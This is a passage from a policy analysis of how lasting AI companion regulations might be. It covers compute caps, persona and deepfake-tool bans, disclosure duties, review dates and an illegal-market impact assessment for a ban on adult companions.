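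A limit based on computing power can also erode even if everyone obeys it. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model needs 64 units of computation today and the law allows 16, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after 16 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would restrict more companies.

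No existing ban closely resembles this one, so its rank is the least certain. A limit with strong international inspection could last for decades, while one adopted by a single country could collapse within a year or two.

### Persona limits, image tools and disclosure

Feature limits on personas are less exposed than access bans because users keep a lawful product that gives them part of what they want. How much less depends on the severity of the limit. Few adults would look for an illegal chatbot just because the legal one says goodbye promptly, but a companion that can't remember yesterday or express affection is a much poorer substitute. New York's law for minors is therefore closer to the access bans in how exposed it is.

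Bans on tools for making sexual images of real people without consent have unusually strong support. Victims can identify themselves and complain, and few people will publicly defend the product. Publishing such images has been a federal crime in the US since May 2025, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to ban the tools themselves.

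The tools are still easy to copy and use in private. The news outlet Indicator studied 85 such websites in 2025 and found that they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them, so pressure on a few large companies could disrupt most of the sites. That year Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned content depicting real people after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media then reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to another site, Hugging Face. Repeal looks very unlikely, but evasion will probably continue.

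Disclosure duties are the least exposed because companies can comply cheaply and users lose almost nothing. They may also change very little. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that only 1.3% of the forum community it studied treated their companions as fully human. The forum's name mentions AI, so a disclosure would tell the other members nothing new.

### Choosing what to restrict

If legislators are worried about people becoming dependent on AI companions, limiting certain features can cover more companions than banning companion apps, because most companions run on general assistants. *Neural steering vectors* found that relationship-seeking behavior gradually increased across 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025. A law that covers only companion apps would not address this trend.

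Rules about default settings may be a good compromise. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 74.8% of regular users don't usually change a chatbot's tone. A less warm default would therefore affect most conversations, while adults who wanted a warmer character could still choose one. But people who are strongly attached to a companion are probably among the most likely to change the setting.

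Another option is to restrict only the people whose use causes harm. Caulkins describes programmes that take away the "license to drink" from people with repeated alcohol offences. Studies have linked such programmes to fewer arrests for drunk driving and domestic violence, and to lower mortality. An AI version would be harder to run fairly because a company would have to infer dependence from private conversations, whereas a court can establish that someone drove drunk.

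### Who should carry the duty

Placing the duty on providers doesn't guarantee compliance, as Australia's social media ban has shown. Such a duty needs inspections, and penalties larger than what a provider gains by ignoring the rule. It also has to cover intermediaries such as app stores, or a small foreign app can remain available there after larger companies comply.

How a law defines the restricted product matters as much as its penalties. MultiState reports that most state companion laws exempt virtual assistants and AI features in games, so people could still use close substitutes for a restricted app. Some states apply their limits to everyone so that companies don't have to check ages. This protects privacy but gives adults a reason to oppose rules meant mainly for children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills across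 the states. A company may therefore face several definitions and withdraw a feature everywhere.

### A safer product and time to adjust

A safer lawful version helps a rule last only if people accept it as a substitute. Caulkins gives the example of legal Off-Track Betting, which was created partly to compete with illegal gambling but failed to. A safer AI companion would have to keep some of what people value, such as memory and a stable character, while removing manipulative farewells and adding help for users in crisis.

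The demand for adult role play will test this approach. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI announced plans in October 2025 to support mature content for verified adults in ChatGPT, but abandoned them in March 2026. Some of those adults may now use open-weight models with fewer safeguards, but no study has measured how many switched for this reason.

Users also need time and practical help when a product closes. In the Reddit study by Do and colleagues, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose by 49% more when the company gave no practical help than when it gave some. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 7% to 108%. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's feelings of loss.

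China's companion rules require companies to give notice and let users copy their data, but Yuan and colleagues found that companies differed in how much time and access they gave. A copy of old conversations also helps some users more than others. One user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) was content to move: "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Yet *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* found few such accounts among people protesting the loss of GPT-4o. It proposes archives and optional access to old models.

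A rule could let existing adult users keep their AI companions but forbid new accounts. This would preserve the strongest attachments, and the exempt group would shrink over time. But companies would have to maintain old models, perhaps for years, and users could sell or share exempt accounts.

### Review dates

A law can require a review or expire automatically, but automatic expiry lets opponents end the law by blocking its renewal. The US ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons took effect in 1994 with a ten-year limit. Congress didn't renew it, so it ended in 2004 without a vote to repeal it.

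The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals instead requires a scientific assessment at least every four years. The ban continues unless governments change it, and after each assessment they can tighten existing controls without waiting for every country to ratify a new treaty.

AI rules need frequent review because the products change quickly. A useful review would rely on measures chosen in advance, such as the share of minors using AI companions, the number of adults wrongly locked out and the use of unregulated substitutes, so that a government can't pick whichever figure looks best afterwards. But if the rules change often, companies may delay compliance because they expect another change.

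### An impact assessment for an adult companion ban

Caulkins proposed an Illegal Market Impact Assessment, which would forecast how buyers and sellers would respond to a ban. He modelled it on the environmental reviews that US law has required since 1969. He points out that the usual process for banning a drug covers its health risks and potential for abuse, but not the illegal market that might follow.

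Assessing a ban on AI companions for adults would start with demand. Pew found that 4% of American adults, or about 11 million people, use chatbots for companionship. Ipsos found that 10% of recent AI users, or about 5% of all adults, had ever used AI for friendship or companionship. A broader survey, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, found that 27% of adult internet users had social or emotional interactions with general assistants. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, considered the AI a friend.

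The table uses Pew's figure and the estimate that about a fifth of companions run on dedicated apps.

| | Ban on dedicated companion apps | Ban on any continuing AI persona |
|---|---|---|
| Adults directly affected | About 2 million | About 11 million |
| Closest lawful substitute | General assistants | Chatbots without memory or character |
| Main enforcers | App stores and payment firms | Also every maker of a general assistant |
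| Main form of evasion | Little need for any | Foreign sites and models run at home |
| Main risk | Users move and little else changes | Companies monitor private conversations |

The narrow ban would be easy to enforce but would miss most AI companionship. The broad ban would catch it only if companies could tell a user in a forbidden relationship from a novelist testing dialogue or a widow asking for comfort. Companies would often block permitted uses and miss forbidden ones.

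The illegal market would differ greatly from the one under Prohibition. Copies cost so little that sellers could not charge much for a basic companion, and Caulkins notes that online trade offers few opportunities for violence when buyers and sellers never meet. The larger danger would be that sites with no lawful business to protect could leak the intimate conversations they collect or use them for blackmail.

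If 1.3% of the 11 million now use local models, that is about 140,000 people. A tenfold increase under a broad ban would bring the number to only 13% of today's users. Many others would probably stop, since 31.1% of people in the British survey who had tried an AI companion had used one only once or twice. The assessment would have to weigh any reduction in harm against the comfort that users lost and the distress of those who lost a long relationship.

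A published assessment should also make testable predictions. For the narrow ban, one reasonable prediction is that downloads of companion apps would fall by more than half within a year, while the number of adults using AI for companionship would fall by less than a fifth. For the broad ban, total use might fall by more than half, with fewer than 15% of former users running a companion at home. Confidence in these numbers is low, but surveys before and after a ban could test them.

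### Two objections

A ban can reduce harm even when some people evade it, as several older bans show. American drinking fell sharply in the early 1920s despite bootlegging, and state abortion bans led to more births even though many patients could get pills by post.

Whether a leaky ban reduces total harm depends on who stops using the technology and what happens to those who continue. Suppose a ban on AI companions removes 70% of users, and the remaining 30% previously suffered 30% of the harm. If unregulated products double their risk, total harm falls to 60% of its old level. But if the remaining users are the most dependent and previously suffered half of the harm, doubling their risk leaves total harm unchanged. Nobody has good enough data on companions to say which example is closer to the truth.

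The other objection is that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't last. A temporary limit may protect children while companies build safer products, or give a government time to learn what a new model can do. The drug policy scholar Mark Kleiman, whom Caulkins cites, observed that a government can choose between the problems of prohibition and those of legalisation but can't avoid both. How long a rule lasts doesn't determine which problems are worse.

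Some rules last because they require very little, as disclosure duties may. Rules can also last while doing serious harm. American sodomy laws survived for generations, and Caulkins cites an estimate that police arrested between 6,600 and 21,600 people a year from 1946 to 1961 for nonconforming gender or sexual behaviour.
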